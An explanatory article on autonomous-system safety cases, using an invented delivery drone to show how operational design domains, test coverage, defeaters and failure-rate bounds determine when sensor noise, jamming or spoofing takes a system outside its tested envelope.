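# Operational design domain exit: withdrawing a safety claim when sensor noise or electronic warfare goes beyond the tested envelope

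## What a safety case claims, and under which conditions

An automated system, such as a self-driving car or a drone, exits its operational design domain when it leaves the conditions for which its makers designed and tested it. Their argument that the system is safe rests on tests under those conditions. If fog blurs a camera's pictures more than it did in any test, or a hostile transmitter jams a navigation signal that was always clear in testing, the test results no longer apply. The people responsible for the system then withdraw the safety claim for the affected operations, which means they stop claiming that the system is safe but do not claim that it has become dangerous.

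ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance for equipment projects at the UK Ministry of Defence, gives a common definition of a safety case: a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The evidence may be factual, historical or analytical, and may include test results and expert judgement.

A safety case provides assurance. According to Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a primer from the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, assurance gives decision makers a measure of confidence but does not promise complete safety. The primer also calls for the safety case to include evidence against the system. It advises testers to try to make the system misbehave, and warns that if they find no negative evidence, they have probably not looked hard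 enough.

### An invented delivery drone

Take a delivery drone as an example. No such aircraft exists, and its figures are round ones for easy arithmetic. It carries parcels to customers' gardens and lands there without a pilot, steering by satellite navigation until the landing spot comes into view and by camera from there down. Its maker claims fewer than one unsafe landing per 1,000 flights, and makes that claim for these conditions only:

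| Condition | Limit | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Daylight | The camera's view of the landing spot |
| Wind | Up to 10 m/s | Holding steady during the descent |
| Camera picture | Image-sharpness score of at least 0.1 | Finding the spot and seeing people on it |
| Satellite signals | At least 35 dB-Hz | Reaching the right garden |

The drone's computer calculates the sharpness score from each picture, and the score drops when fog, dirt or motion blur removes fine detail. The figure for satellite signals is the ratio of the signal's power to the power of the background noise in a one-hertz slice of radio spectrum. The scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 10 dB-Hz multiplies the ratio by ten. The signal is about 3,200 times as strong as the noise in that slice at 35 dB-Hz, and about 320 times as strong at 25 dB-Hz.

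Together the four limits mark out the drone's tested envelope, meaning the conditions, singly and in combination, for which the maker has test evidence.

### The parts of the argument

An argument, as the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) has it, is a "connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim". Engineers use the notation, GSN for short, to draw an argument as a tree, with the top-level claim at the head, narrower claims under it and evidence at the foot. In words, the drone's argument has three levels:

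- At the top stands one claim: inside the envelope, the drone makes fewer than one unsafe landing per 1,000 flights.
- In the middle stand three claims that carry it. Satellite navigation brings the drone near enough for the camera to see the landing spot. The camera software finds the spot and detects anyone standing on it. The flight controls hold the drone steady down to the ground.
- At the bottom stands the evidence for each: position errors from test flights with signals of 35 dB-Hz or more, results of daylight landings with sharpness scores of 0.1 or more, and touchdown records in winds up to 10 m/s.

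In GSN, a claim is a "goal" and a reference to an item of evidence is a "solution". Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a software manual, describes a "strategy" as the kind of inference that links a goal to the goals beneath it. The strategy in the drone's safety case is to argue over the three things a landing needs. A "justification" gives the reason for arguing that way.

Two further parts, context and assumptions, matter a great deal once conditions change. Adelard, a maker of safety-case software, describes context as defining the terms in use or the operational setting. For the drone, context covers what counts as an unsafe landing and the four limits. An assumption is a proposition that the argument needs but does not support. For instance, the drone's maker assumes, without a supporting test result, that the navigation signals reaching the receiver come from real satellites.

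The conditions attached to a piece of evidence apply to every claim above it in the tree. If every landing trial took place in daylight, the claim about the camera holds only for daylight, and so does the top-level claim. The top-level claim also depends on every branch, so if the camera evidence no longer applies, the top-level claim is no longer supported, even if the wind trials were excellent.

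The example simply stipulates the figure of one in 1,000, but real projects find it hard to decide what counts as sufficiently safe. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, leave the definition of "sufficiently safe" to others. They do so because people may judge the risk from an autonomous machine differently from the same risk from a conventional one, and because autonomy brings new risks that must be weighed against its benefits.

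### The environment as part of the claim

The drone's claim would be much bolder without its four conditions. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the US defence establishment, gives every AI system the same top-level claim. It begins with a condition, "While operating within its defined scope", and the rest is that the system will achieve what its users intend, with no unacceptable risks, for as long as it exists.

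The opening clause makes the claim conditional. The claim does not cover thick fog, so a drone that hovers in thick fog does not disprove it. This limit does little to help the operator, because the drone still has to land.

Hawkins and colleagues support their top-level claim, that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, with one claim about operation inside the defined operating context and another about operation outside it. Operation outside may be planned, as when a human operator takes the controls, or unplanned. Under similar guidance for vehicles from the University of York, the maker has to show that the vehicle is safe within its operating conditions, that it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. On either scheme, an exit removes the support for the claim about operation inside the context. The safety case then depends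 entirely on what the maker can show about operation outside, which needs its own evidence.

Hawkins and colleagues also ask for an argument that the maker has described the operating context well enough to support safe operation. A list of limits that leaves out something important would not meet this requirement, even if the drone stayed within every limit on the list.

The people who operate the system also need to know its limits. A dispatcher who doesn't know about the 10 m/s wind limit could send the drone out in stronger winds. When a project goes ahead with restrictions on use, ASEMS tells its managers to consider how to communicate and enforce them, and whether several restrictions might interact to reduce safety.

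Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, doubt that people can describe an environment well on a machine's behalf. They accept that every safety case should describe the environment in which its system will work, and they give a traditional example where this goes well. Engineers build a system for a certain temperature range, with restrictions in high humidity, and simple sensors show when the temperature or humidity is outside these limits. The human operator understands the environment much as the designers did and can step in.

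Ryan and McDermid argue that this shared understanding is missing with machine learning. A learned component processes arrays of numbers, and it may handle badly situations that a person would not find difficult. They cite an image recogniser that labelled street art on a building as a bus. The drone's camera software might likewise fail over an odd pattern of paving on a bright, still day. They would rather probe the trained model to find out where it works, but they do not yet know how feasible this is. A safety case still needs stated conditions, but their objection weakens the inference from "all the listed conditions hold" to "the tests apply".

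### The operational design domain

The standard name for the conditions a system is designed for is the operational design domain, or ODD. The term comes from the car industry, and the usual reference is J3016, published by the engineering association SAE International. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

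One of SAE's examples is a driverless lorry that collects parts from a sea port and takes them to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the port and the specific roads on that route, during the day only. A neighbouring road is outside the ODD even if it has the same width and surface.

The first edition of J3016, from 2014, relied more on the term "driving mode", meaning a type of driving with its own demands, such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a traffic jam. In the second edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), ODD became the preferred term for many of those uses, and driving modes became one part of an ODD, alongside place, weather, traffic, speed and time. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) traces the present wording to the June 2018 edition.

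The idea has since spread to ships, trains and farm robots. In aviation, Ryan and McDermid count a 2024 European Union Aviation Safety Agency concept paper among the documents now converging on it.

SAE defines an ODD by the conditions designers intended the system to handle, which can include conditions they never tested. If a maker designs a car for rain but tests it only in drizzle, a downpour is inside the ODD but outside the tested envelope, and the safety case has no test results for it. For a safety case, the relevant exit is therefore leaving the tested envelope, wherever the ODD ends.

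### Noise, jamming and spoofing

Sensor noise is variation in a sensor's readings that does not come from the thing it measures, such as the speckle in a photograph taken at dusk. Dim light, heat and vibration can increase it. Fog instead reduces the scene's contrast before the light reaches the lens, but this also leaves the landing software with less usable information.

Electronic warfare is the military use of the radio spectrum to disrupt, deceive or exploit an opponent's systems and to protect one's own. Jamming, one of its methods, drowns out a radio signal with stronger noise. Navigation satellites orbit some 20,000 kilometres up and their signals arrive very faint, so a small transmitter near the drone can jam them. Spoofing sends false signals that a receiver accepts as real, so the drone calculates the wrong position. Civilians can also jam and spoof, so a drone may encounter either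 far from any war.

Jamming and spoofing affect the drone's safety case differently. Effective jamming pushes the signal figure below 35 dB-Hz, which clearly puts the drone outside one of its four limits. A spoofed signal can arrive at 45 dB-Hz, well above that threshold. The drone is then within all four limits but flying in conditions that no test covered, because the maker tested with real satellites and only assumed that the signals would be genuine.

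### Exit, breakdown and accident

SAE International distinguishes an ODD exit from a broken component, though the two are easy to confuse. Its definition of fallback, the response when normal driving can no longer continue, says that a fallback may follow either an ODD exit or a system failure, which is a malfunction that stops the automation from reliably doing its share of the driving. SAE's examples of failure include a faulty radar and a burst tyre. Normal operation requires the vehicle to be within its ODD with no such failure occurring.

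A drone can leave its tested envelope without any part failing. Suppose it flies into fog thicker than any in its tests. Its motors, receiver and camera still work perfectly, but the sharpness score falls to 0.04, which is outside the envelope. A part can also fail inside the envelope, as when a motor seizes on a clear, calm noon while light, wind, picture and signals are all within their limits. Sometimes a failure causes an exit. For example, a cracked lens can lower the sharpness score to 0.04 in bright sunshine.

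An exit is closer to a hazard than to a mishap. Kapusta and colleagues adopt most of the vocabulary of US military system safety, in which a mishap is an event or series of events that results in harm, and a hazard is a real or potential condition that can lead to harm. Harm includes injury and damage to property or the mission. An exit can occur without a mishap, as when the drone in the fog lands gently in the right garden. A drone can also have a mishap while inside its operational design domain, for example by clipping a garden chair in perfect weather. A single landing of that kind is compatible with the maker's claim, which allows for some unsafe landings as long as there are fewer than one per 1,000 flights.

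## How the tested envelope is defined

To define a tested envelope, a maker turns each condition that could affect safety into a parameter, meaning a quantity or category that someone can check. "Good weather" becomes a wind speed, a rainfall rate and a visibility in metres. The maker then records which values the tests included, and in which combinations.

### Turning conditions into parameters

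Makers can start from published taxonomies, ordered lists of conditions to consider. PAS 1883, from the British standards body BSI, and the international standard ISO 34503 both come from the car industry. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) presents the ISO taxonomy as a tree with three main branches. Scenery covers fixed surroundings such as lanes and junctions. Environmental conditions include wind, rain, fog and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are moving things, such as other traffic.

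The ISO standard describes all this in ordinary language, so Skoglund and colleagues translate it into a form that software can check. In their example, the software accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. The engineer must choose between left-hand and right-hand traffic because the template has no default.

A restrictive definition of the domain includes only the conditions it lists, while a permissive one includes everything except the conditions it rules out. If nobody thought of volcanic ash, an ash cloud would be outside the domain under a restrictive definition but inside it under a permissive one. The restrictive form suits a safety case better because a maker is unlikely to have test results for a condition nobody thought of.

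Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, adapt the ISO scheme to drones. Their tree has entries for landing pads, nearby buildings and other drones. They grade rainfall from none to cloudburst, with specific values for each grade. They warn that some parameters are easy to write down but hard to measure. For example, a sensor might not distinguish cobblestones from concrete. If no sensor can check a limit, the operator gets no warning when the system crosses it.

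How finely to divide each condition is a matter of judgement. Hawkins and colleagues, who call their description of the environment an operational domain model, give the example of an office robot whose model lists only "walls" and "doors". This omits that some are translucent, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, may fail to detect those. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they would list children and adults separately. But each extra distinction multiplies the number of combinations, and too many combinations make the analysis unmanageable.

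The envelope needs to specify how often each value occurs as well as its range, because the drone's safety claim is an average over many flights. Suppose the drone makes 2 unsafe landings per 10,000 flights when its pictures are sharp, and 50 per 10,000 when they are hazy but still score above 0.1. If nine flights in ten have sharp pictures, the average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8 per 10,000, and the claim of fewer than one in 1,000 holds. If half the flights are hazy, as in a misty autumn, the average rises to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 50 = 26 per 10,000, which is more than twice the claimed limit even though every flight stayed within the ranges.

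*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this kind of change a covariate shift, meaning that the inputs arrive in different proportions while the correct answer for each input stays the same. To guard against it, the maker has to state how often each condition occurred in the tests, as well as the limits of the conditions tested.

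### The system's domain and the learned component's domain

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, uses two terms where the car industry uses one. Its March 2024 concept paper defines the operational domain as the set of conditions for the whole system. The ODD applies only to the part containing the learned model and the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. On the drone, that part is the landing software.

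The two domains need different parameters because the landing software receives pictures and has no direct measurement of the wind. Wind affects those pictures by tilting the drone and shaking the camera. EASA therefore expects developers to add parameters for the sensor, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration, and to trace these back to the system's own parameters where they can.

The ranges can differ too, and the learned component often has the narrower ones. In a drone trial, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) confined its person detector to heights of 20 to 50 metres because people looked too small from higher up and too large from lower down. A delivery drone with that detector would leave the detector's ODD on every landing, even in perfect weather, so its safety case would need some other protection for people during the last 20 metres.

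As an exception, EASA allows the component's range to be wider than the system's if this improves the model. The delivery drone's developers might train its software on pictures with sharpness scores down to 0.05 so that it performs better near the limit of 0.1. The drone's own limit would stay at 0.1 until landing tests supported a lower one.

EASA also lets the range of one parameter depend on the value of another. The drone might cope with a 10 m/s wind over an open lawn but only 6 m/s between two houses, where gusts are less predictable. Experts in both the whole system and the learned component should review the parameters, their ranges and these dependencies.

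EASA has left much of the method to developers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a table format for defining both domains because developers lack further guidance. EASA (2026) lists a proposed third issue of the concept paper, published in June 2026, as a step towards future rules, so the terms may also change.

### Intended, tested, handled and met

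Designers, testers, the trained model and the outside world each determine a different set of conditions. Suppose the drone's turn out as follows:

| Set | What determines it | The drone's case |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | The designers' decision | Gardens all year round, including in snow |
| Tested | The test records | Gardens from April to October |
| Handled | What the trained model can do | Most gardens, but none with a certain striped paving |
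| Met in the field | Customers, weather and chance | Gardens, and now and then a flat roof |

A snowy garden is inside the operational design domain but outside the tested envelope, and the flat roof is outside both. The striped paving is the most awkward case because the drone can fail there even when every listed condition matches the tests, such as on a mild day in June.

Hodge and colleagues classify the failures of a learned model in a similar way, using road signs as their example. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may not learn it if it appears in only a few training pictures. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of the training settings its developers chose. More pictures could help with the rare sign, but the last problem calls for a change in training.

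People can also overlook scenarios inside the intended domain. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on a city street, so some will go unidentified and will not be assessed for danger. They suggest checking the list against data from systems already in operation, but this helps only after the system, or a similar one, has encountered the missing scenario.

Gaps like the striped paving lead Ryan and McDermid to doubt human descriptions of a machine's environment. Conversely, fog and rain are hard for people but may not cause an image classifier to fail. They cite the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, as a deadly example of a model that represented its surroundings poorly. The car's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and losing track of their path.

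More tests and training data would "plug a few more holes", in their words, and might create false confidence. Their alternative is to probe the trained model. Engineers would then deal with each gap elsewhere in the system if they could, and retrain the model only if the gap were dangerous and they had no better remedy. Retraining can change what the model handles and make the earlier safety analysis out of date.

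Probing feeds the model chosen inputs, so, like testing, it only samples the conditions the model handles. A dispatcher can check the wind speed before take-off, but not whether a garden will expose an undiscovered gap in the model.

### Deriving the domain from data

Another response is to derive the boundary from recorded data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) treats each recorded state of a system as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. For the drone, one point might be a wind of 4 m/s, a sharpness score of 0.6 and a signal of 42 dB-Hz.

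Their method gives any new condition a closeness to each recorded point, between 0 and 1, which falls away along a bell-shaped curve as the distance grows. It then combines these values into one score:

score = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − a_N)

Here a₁ to a_N measure how close the condition is to each of the N records. If a condition has a closeness of 0.6 to one record, 0.5 to another and almost none to the rest, its score is about 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Developers use held-back records to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of genuine conditions, such as 10%.

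This method can leave holes in the domain where there are no data. A simpler method, the convex hull, draws a boundary around the outermost records and accepts everything inside it. Christensen and colleagues compared the two on data from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, after declaring one region of the data out of bounds. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points in that region. Their method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% after they gave it examples of points to exclude.

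The method's drawback is that it rejects many valid conditions. With the 10% setting, it recognised only 59% of the sampled points inside the known domain of the vertical collision-avoidance system, and 46% for the horizontal one, because large parts of both domains had no recorded data. Rejecting a valid condition is safer than accepting an invalid one, but a delivery drone that did so half the time would complete few deliveries.

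A bigger limitation, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that dense data show where a system has operated but not whether it was safe there. If the drone had often flown in dangerous conditions, the method would include those conditions in the domain. A maker could apply the method to test records to map the tested envelope, but would still have to check the test results.

### Untested combinations inside the limits

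The drone's four limits mark only the outer edge of its tested envelope. Some combinations of conditions within those limits remain untested, because testers cannot fly every one.

Suppose the maker divides daylight, wind, picture sharpness and satellite signal into four levels each, and distinguishes four kinds of ground: grass, paving, gravel and decking. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 combinations. Sixty test flights with one landing each would cover at most 60 of them, or 5.9%. Sixty landings are also far too few to demonstrate a rate of one in 1,000.

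A report that took the conditions one at a time would hide untested combinations. With five conditions at four levels each, four flights are enough to include every level of every condition, if the first has all five at level one, the second has all five at level two, and so on. Each range would then look fully covered, even though 1,020 of the 1,024 combinations were untested.

A drone can therefore be inside every single range and still be in an untested combination:

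| Flight | Wind | Sharpness score | Satellite signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on a clear, windy day | 9 m/s | 0.70 | 43 dB-Hz |
| Test in still mist | 1 m/s | 0.15 | 43 dB-Hz |
| Delivery in windblown drizzle | 9 m/s | 0.15 | 43 dB-Hz |

The delivery is outside the tested envelope if no other test was closer, even though it passes all four limits and the tests included each of its values. The combination of a poor picture and a strong wind could matter because the software needs longer to find the landing spot, and the drone drifts further in that time.

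Careful planning makes 60 flights more informative than the 5.9% figure alone would indicate. The maker can cover every pair of levels from different conditions, such as strong wind with a poor picture, in 16 well-chosen flights. Covering every group of three takes at least 64 flights, because there are 640 such groups and each flight covers only 10. This approach assumes that dangerous interactions involve only two or three conditions at once.

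Real systems have the same problem on a larger scale. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, measured coverage for VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided its five variables into small intervals, which gave 55,296,000 combinations. They then ignored the system's previous advice and assumed that the other aircraft stayed level, which reduced the number to 192,000. Their 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations covered only 6,455 of these combinations, or 3.36%. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, and many rows repeated nearly the same situation.

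Stefani and colleagues next removed combinations that could not lead to a collision. An aircraft that can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute can change height by about 533 feet in ten seconds. They count a vertical gap of 100 feet as a near collision, so ten seconds before closest approach, only gaps up to about 633 feet matter. They also removed cases in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. The data covered 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. The percentage fell because most of the covered combinations were among those removed, but the list of missing tests became shorter and more relevant.

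These reductions depend on the assumptions behind them. The other aircraft always flew level, so the figures do not apply to encounters in which both aircraft climb or descend. The drone's maker could make a similar mistake by excluding the combination of bright sunshine and a very blurred picture, on the ground that fog blurs the picture but also dims the light. A dirty lens can blur the picture in bright sunshine.

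Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered when a single data point falls in it, regardless of how the system behaved. Coverage therefore shows only that a test took place, so the maker needs separate evidence that the system behaved correctly. Wide intervals can hide a dangerous gap, but narrowing them can make the number of combinations too large to test.

### Noise and interference as parameters

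Sensor noise and radio interference can go into the same scheme. Five parameters cover much of what the drone might meet:

| Parameter | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Strength of the wanted signal compared with random noise | A picture at 26 dB, with brightness about 20 times its random variation |
| Visibility | Greatest distance at which an observer can make out a dark object | 200 m in fog |
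| Interference strength | Power of the interference compared with the wanted signal, at the receiver | 20 dB, or 100 times as strong as the satellite signal |
| Duration | How long the interference lasts | A five-second burst or ten minutes |
| Number of sources | How many transmitters interfere at once | One on a lorry, or four around a town |

Interference strength must be measured at the receiver because it depends on distance as well as the transmitter's power. In open air, received power falls with the square of distance, so a 1-watt jammer one kilometre away has the same effect as a 100-watt jammer ten kilometres away. The drone can often still navigate when interference is 100 times as strong as the satellite signal, because its receiver searches for a known pattern in that signal.

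The duration of interference matters because the drone's motion sensors can estimate its position during a gap of a few seconds, but their errors build up over several minutes. The number of sources matters because some antennas can suppress interference from one direction but fail when it comes from four.

Each new parameter also makes the envelope harder to cover with tests. If the maker adds interference strength, duration and number of sources to the earlier five conditions, at four levels each, the number of combinations rises from 1,024 to 65,536. Sixty flights would then cover less than 0.1% of them.

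### Why electronic warfare resists this treatment

Parameters of this kind work reasonably well for accidental interference, such as a faulty transmitter near an airfield. In electronic warfare, however, an opponent chooses the values and can change them after seeing how the drone responds. For example, a jammer's crew that notices steady noise has little effect may switch to short bursts, bring up a second transmitter or start spoofing.

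This undermines the common practice of shortening the list of tests by leaving out very unlikely combinations, which Stefani and colleagues allow if the certification authority agrees. Past rarity is a poor guide against an opponent, who may find an untested combination the most attractive to use. Physical limits still help, because a maker can calculate the most interference that a transmitter of a given power could cause at a given distance, whatever its crew intends.

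The opponent can also change something that the listed parameters do not cover. A new pattern of false signals may have ordinary values for strength, duration and number of sources but differ in a feature that nobody thought to record. Testing more levels of the existing parameters would not reveal that difference.

Test ranges may be unable to reproduce the threat. Testers need the opponent's equipment or an accurate imitation of it, and they may know that equipment only from intelligence reports. A range with a handful of transmitters also cannot recreate a battlefield with dozens, all moving and changing frequency.

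Testers may also lack permission to jam. Jamming signals spread beyond the test site, and those that block satellite navigation can disrupt passing aircraft and the phone networks that take their timing from the same satellites. Authorities therefore restrict where, when and how strongly anyone may jam. Armed forces have another reason to limit jamming, because an opponent within range could record their signals and learn from them.

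Engineers can test indoors with interference at strengths that would be illegal outside, either by feeding it into the receiver through a cable or by putting the whole drone in a shielded chamber. The cable test bypasses the antenna, so it doesn't show how tilting the drone blocks signals from some directions and exposes the antenna to others. Neither test easily reproduces a street where signals bounce off buildings. Computer simulation can cover many more combinations of conditions, but its results depend on how closely the simulated opponent resembles the real one.

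In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) give a general rule that test evidence supports a claim about a system in the field only as far as the system version, conditions, sampled points and measures each match actual use. They write about AI systems that pursue goals with some independence and assist commanders, but the rule applies equally to a jammed receiver. For example, a cable test may use exactly the same receiver as the one in the field, but under conditions that hardly resemble actual use.

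Where testing cannot remove the uncertainty, Richard and colleagues recommend defining when evidence expires and who is responsible for what remains unknown. If the drone's maker did test against jamming, its record might specify a cable test in March 2026 with one transmitter and steady noise up to 20 dB above the satellite signal for up to 60 seconds. The record could also name the engineer responsible and state that the evidence expires in March 2027, or earlier if anyone reports a new jamming method in the delivery area.

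## Why the claim has no support outside the tested envelope

Suppose the drone's maker completes 3,000 test flights inside the envelope without one unsafe landing. A delivery then runs into fog and the sharpness score falls to 0.04, although no test landing took place below 0.1. Nothing has gone wrong on this flight so far. The argument for withdrawing the safety claim from it has four premises and a conclusion:

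1. The claim rests on evidence, which for the landing software is the 3,000 landings.
2. The maker gathered that evidence under certain conditions, including sharpness scores of 0.1 or more.
3. The evidence supports the claim under other conditions only if something justifies extending it to them.
4. The conditions of this flight are different, and nothing justifies the extension.
5. The claim therefore has no support for this flight.

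Anyone can check the first two premises in the maker's records. The other two need more defence, because together they imply that 3,000 good landings provide no support for the safety claim in fog.

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, explains why extending a claim beyond the examined cases needs justification. Chemists who find that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C can conclude that all bismuth does. Someone who melts a few samples of wax at 91°C cannot use the same reasoning to conclude that all wax melts at that temperature. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures. Norton concludes that an inference from examined cases to unexamined ones is only as good as the facts about the subject that justify it. Extending the drone's safety claim to fog would therefore require some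 fact about how its software handles fog.

This may seem to demand too much. Every delivery differs from every test, if only in its date, and nobody can give a separate justification for ignoring each difference. People ordinarily presume that a factor makes no difference unless they know otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* notes. Pollock (2007), in *Probable Probabilities*, defends a presumption of this kind, arguing that it is reasonable to treat two conditions as statistically independent when there is no information to the contrary. On this view, the tests would apply in fog by default, and anyone who wanted to withdraw the claim would have to give a reason.

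There is reason to think fog matters, because it removes the fine detail the software needs to find the landing spot. The presumption that the safety claim still holds is more persuasive when nobody has reason to think a difference matters, as with a newly painted fence.

People who agree on all the facts can also disagree about how strong a justification to require. A reply to Norton, *The Facts of the Matter* (2022), argues that the main disputes about induction depend on judgements about its proper standards and aims. A hobbyist flying over an empty field might reasonably accept a guess about fog that a regulator would reject for deliveries to family gardens.

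### Undercutting and rebutting defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, or to doubt that its evidence supports it. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, uses an example to distinguish the two. Someone who has seen only white swans believes that all swans are white. An ornithologist then tells them that some are not. This statement is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to think the belief is false.

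Next Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. This removes the reason for believing Herbert, but it is no reason to think all swans are white after all, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. Pollock calls Simon's remark an undercutting defeater, because it undermines the link between the evidence and the conclusion.

The same two kinds of doubt can arise about the drone:

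| What the dispatcher learns | Kind of defeater | What follows for landings in this fog |
|---|---|---|
| The sharpness score is 0.04, and no test went below 0.1 | Undercutting | The tests do not show whether the claim is true |
| Ten drones of the same model tried to land in this fog, and three hit a fence | Rebutting | The claim is probably false |

Leaving the tested envelope is normally an undercutting defeater. It removes the support for the safety claim without showing that the claim is false, so withdrawing the claim does not mean calling the drone dangerous. The maker would need separate evidence, such as a measured loss of performance, to say that the drone makes more than one unsafe landing per 1,000 flights in such fog. Sometimes the maker has that evidence because it set the limit at the point where test landings began to fail. Crossing such a limit rebuts the claim, and the maker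 should then say that the drone is unsafe beyond it.

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) collects defeaters from published safety arguments, including several about small drones. One claim is that the wind is within the permitted limits, and its defeater is that the tests used to set the maximum wind speed did not include turbulent wind. In Pollock's terms this is undercutting, since the drone might cope well with turbulence. A defeater may apply only in some conditions, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record with a field for those conditions.

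Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, expresses the same idea in logic. He writes a safety argument as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

The theorem states that the requirement R follows from the design S together with the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. If one assumption is false, the theorem is still valid but no longer gives a reason to believe R, though R may still be true. Rushby points out that a violated assumption does not necessarily mean failure is near, because the system may not need that assumption at the time. For example, if the drone's satellite signal drops to 30 dB-Hz when the camera already has the landing spot in view, the landing may go ahead normally.

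Rushby also describes a more serious case from 2005, in which a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, restarted a unit that supplied motion data to the autopilot. The restart software assumed that at most one of the unit's accelerometers was faulty, but two were. The autopilot responded to essentially random data, and the aircraft made a series of wild movements.

If the rule is to launch only with a supported safety claim, the drone stays on the ground whether the exit undercuts the claim or rebuts it. An undercutting defeater leaves open whether the claim is true, so a dispatcher might be tempted to carry on until something goes wrong. Gohar and colleagues list this kind of reasoning as a fallacy, arguing from ignorance. Their example is the belief that a battery must be healthy because it has never had a fault.

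Philosophers dispute some details of Pollock's account. According to *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2018), Scott Sturgeon has argued that an undercutting defeater works only if the person also has a belief about what the original belief was based on. On that view, a score of 0.04 undercuts the claim only for a dispatcher who knows that the claim is based on landings at 0.1 or more.

### What 3,000 good landings show

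The failure-rate calculation starts by assuming that every flight has the same unknown chance q of an unsafe landing. The chance of n flights in a row without one is then (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, q is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 flights, the bound is one in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, a run of 3,000 good landings would have had less than a 5% chance.

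Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, describe a real use of this method at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Engineers put the computer system that shuts down the reactor through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000. Bishop and Povyakalo also list the assumptions that the international standard IEC 61508 attaches to the calculation. Applied to the drone, they are:

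- The tests contain each condition in the same proportion as later flights do.
- The flights are independent of one another as far as causes of failure are concerned.
- Someone notices every unsafe landing.
- There are more than 100 tests, and none of them fails.

The drone must also stay the same, since new software could have a different failure rate.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, make the standard assumption that an automated vehicle's trips are independent, and give each trip the same chance of a mishap. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, relax the independence assumption by building doubts about it into the calculation, and still obtain a cautious bound.

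An exit breaks the assumption about proportions. The average changes when the mix of conditions changes, as it did in the drone's misty autumn. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the same effect with an image classifier that scores 94% or 86%, depending on the mix of cats and dogs in the test.

In both examples the testers at least had results for every condition. Suppose instead that 2% of the drone's later flights meet fog below the 0.1 limit, and that nobody knows anything about landings in it. For those flights the tests leave open any failure rate up to 1, at which every landing is unsafe. The other 98% keep their bound of 0.001. The bound for all flights together is:

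0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02098

This is about 2.1%, or 21 times the rate the maker claims. Nearly all of it comes from the foggy flights, so even a million more test flights in clear air could not bring it below 2%. This bound is the highest rate consistent with the evidence, and the true rate could be far lower. The calculation also assumes that the 2% share is known. If the untested condition were jamming instead of fog, an opponent could raise the share by moving a transmitter closer to the delivery route. If jamming affected 20% of flights, the bound would be about 20%.

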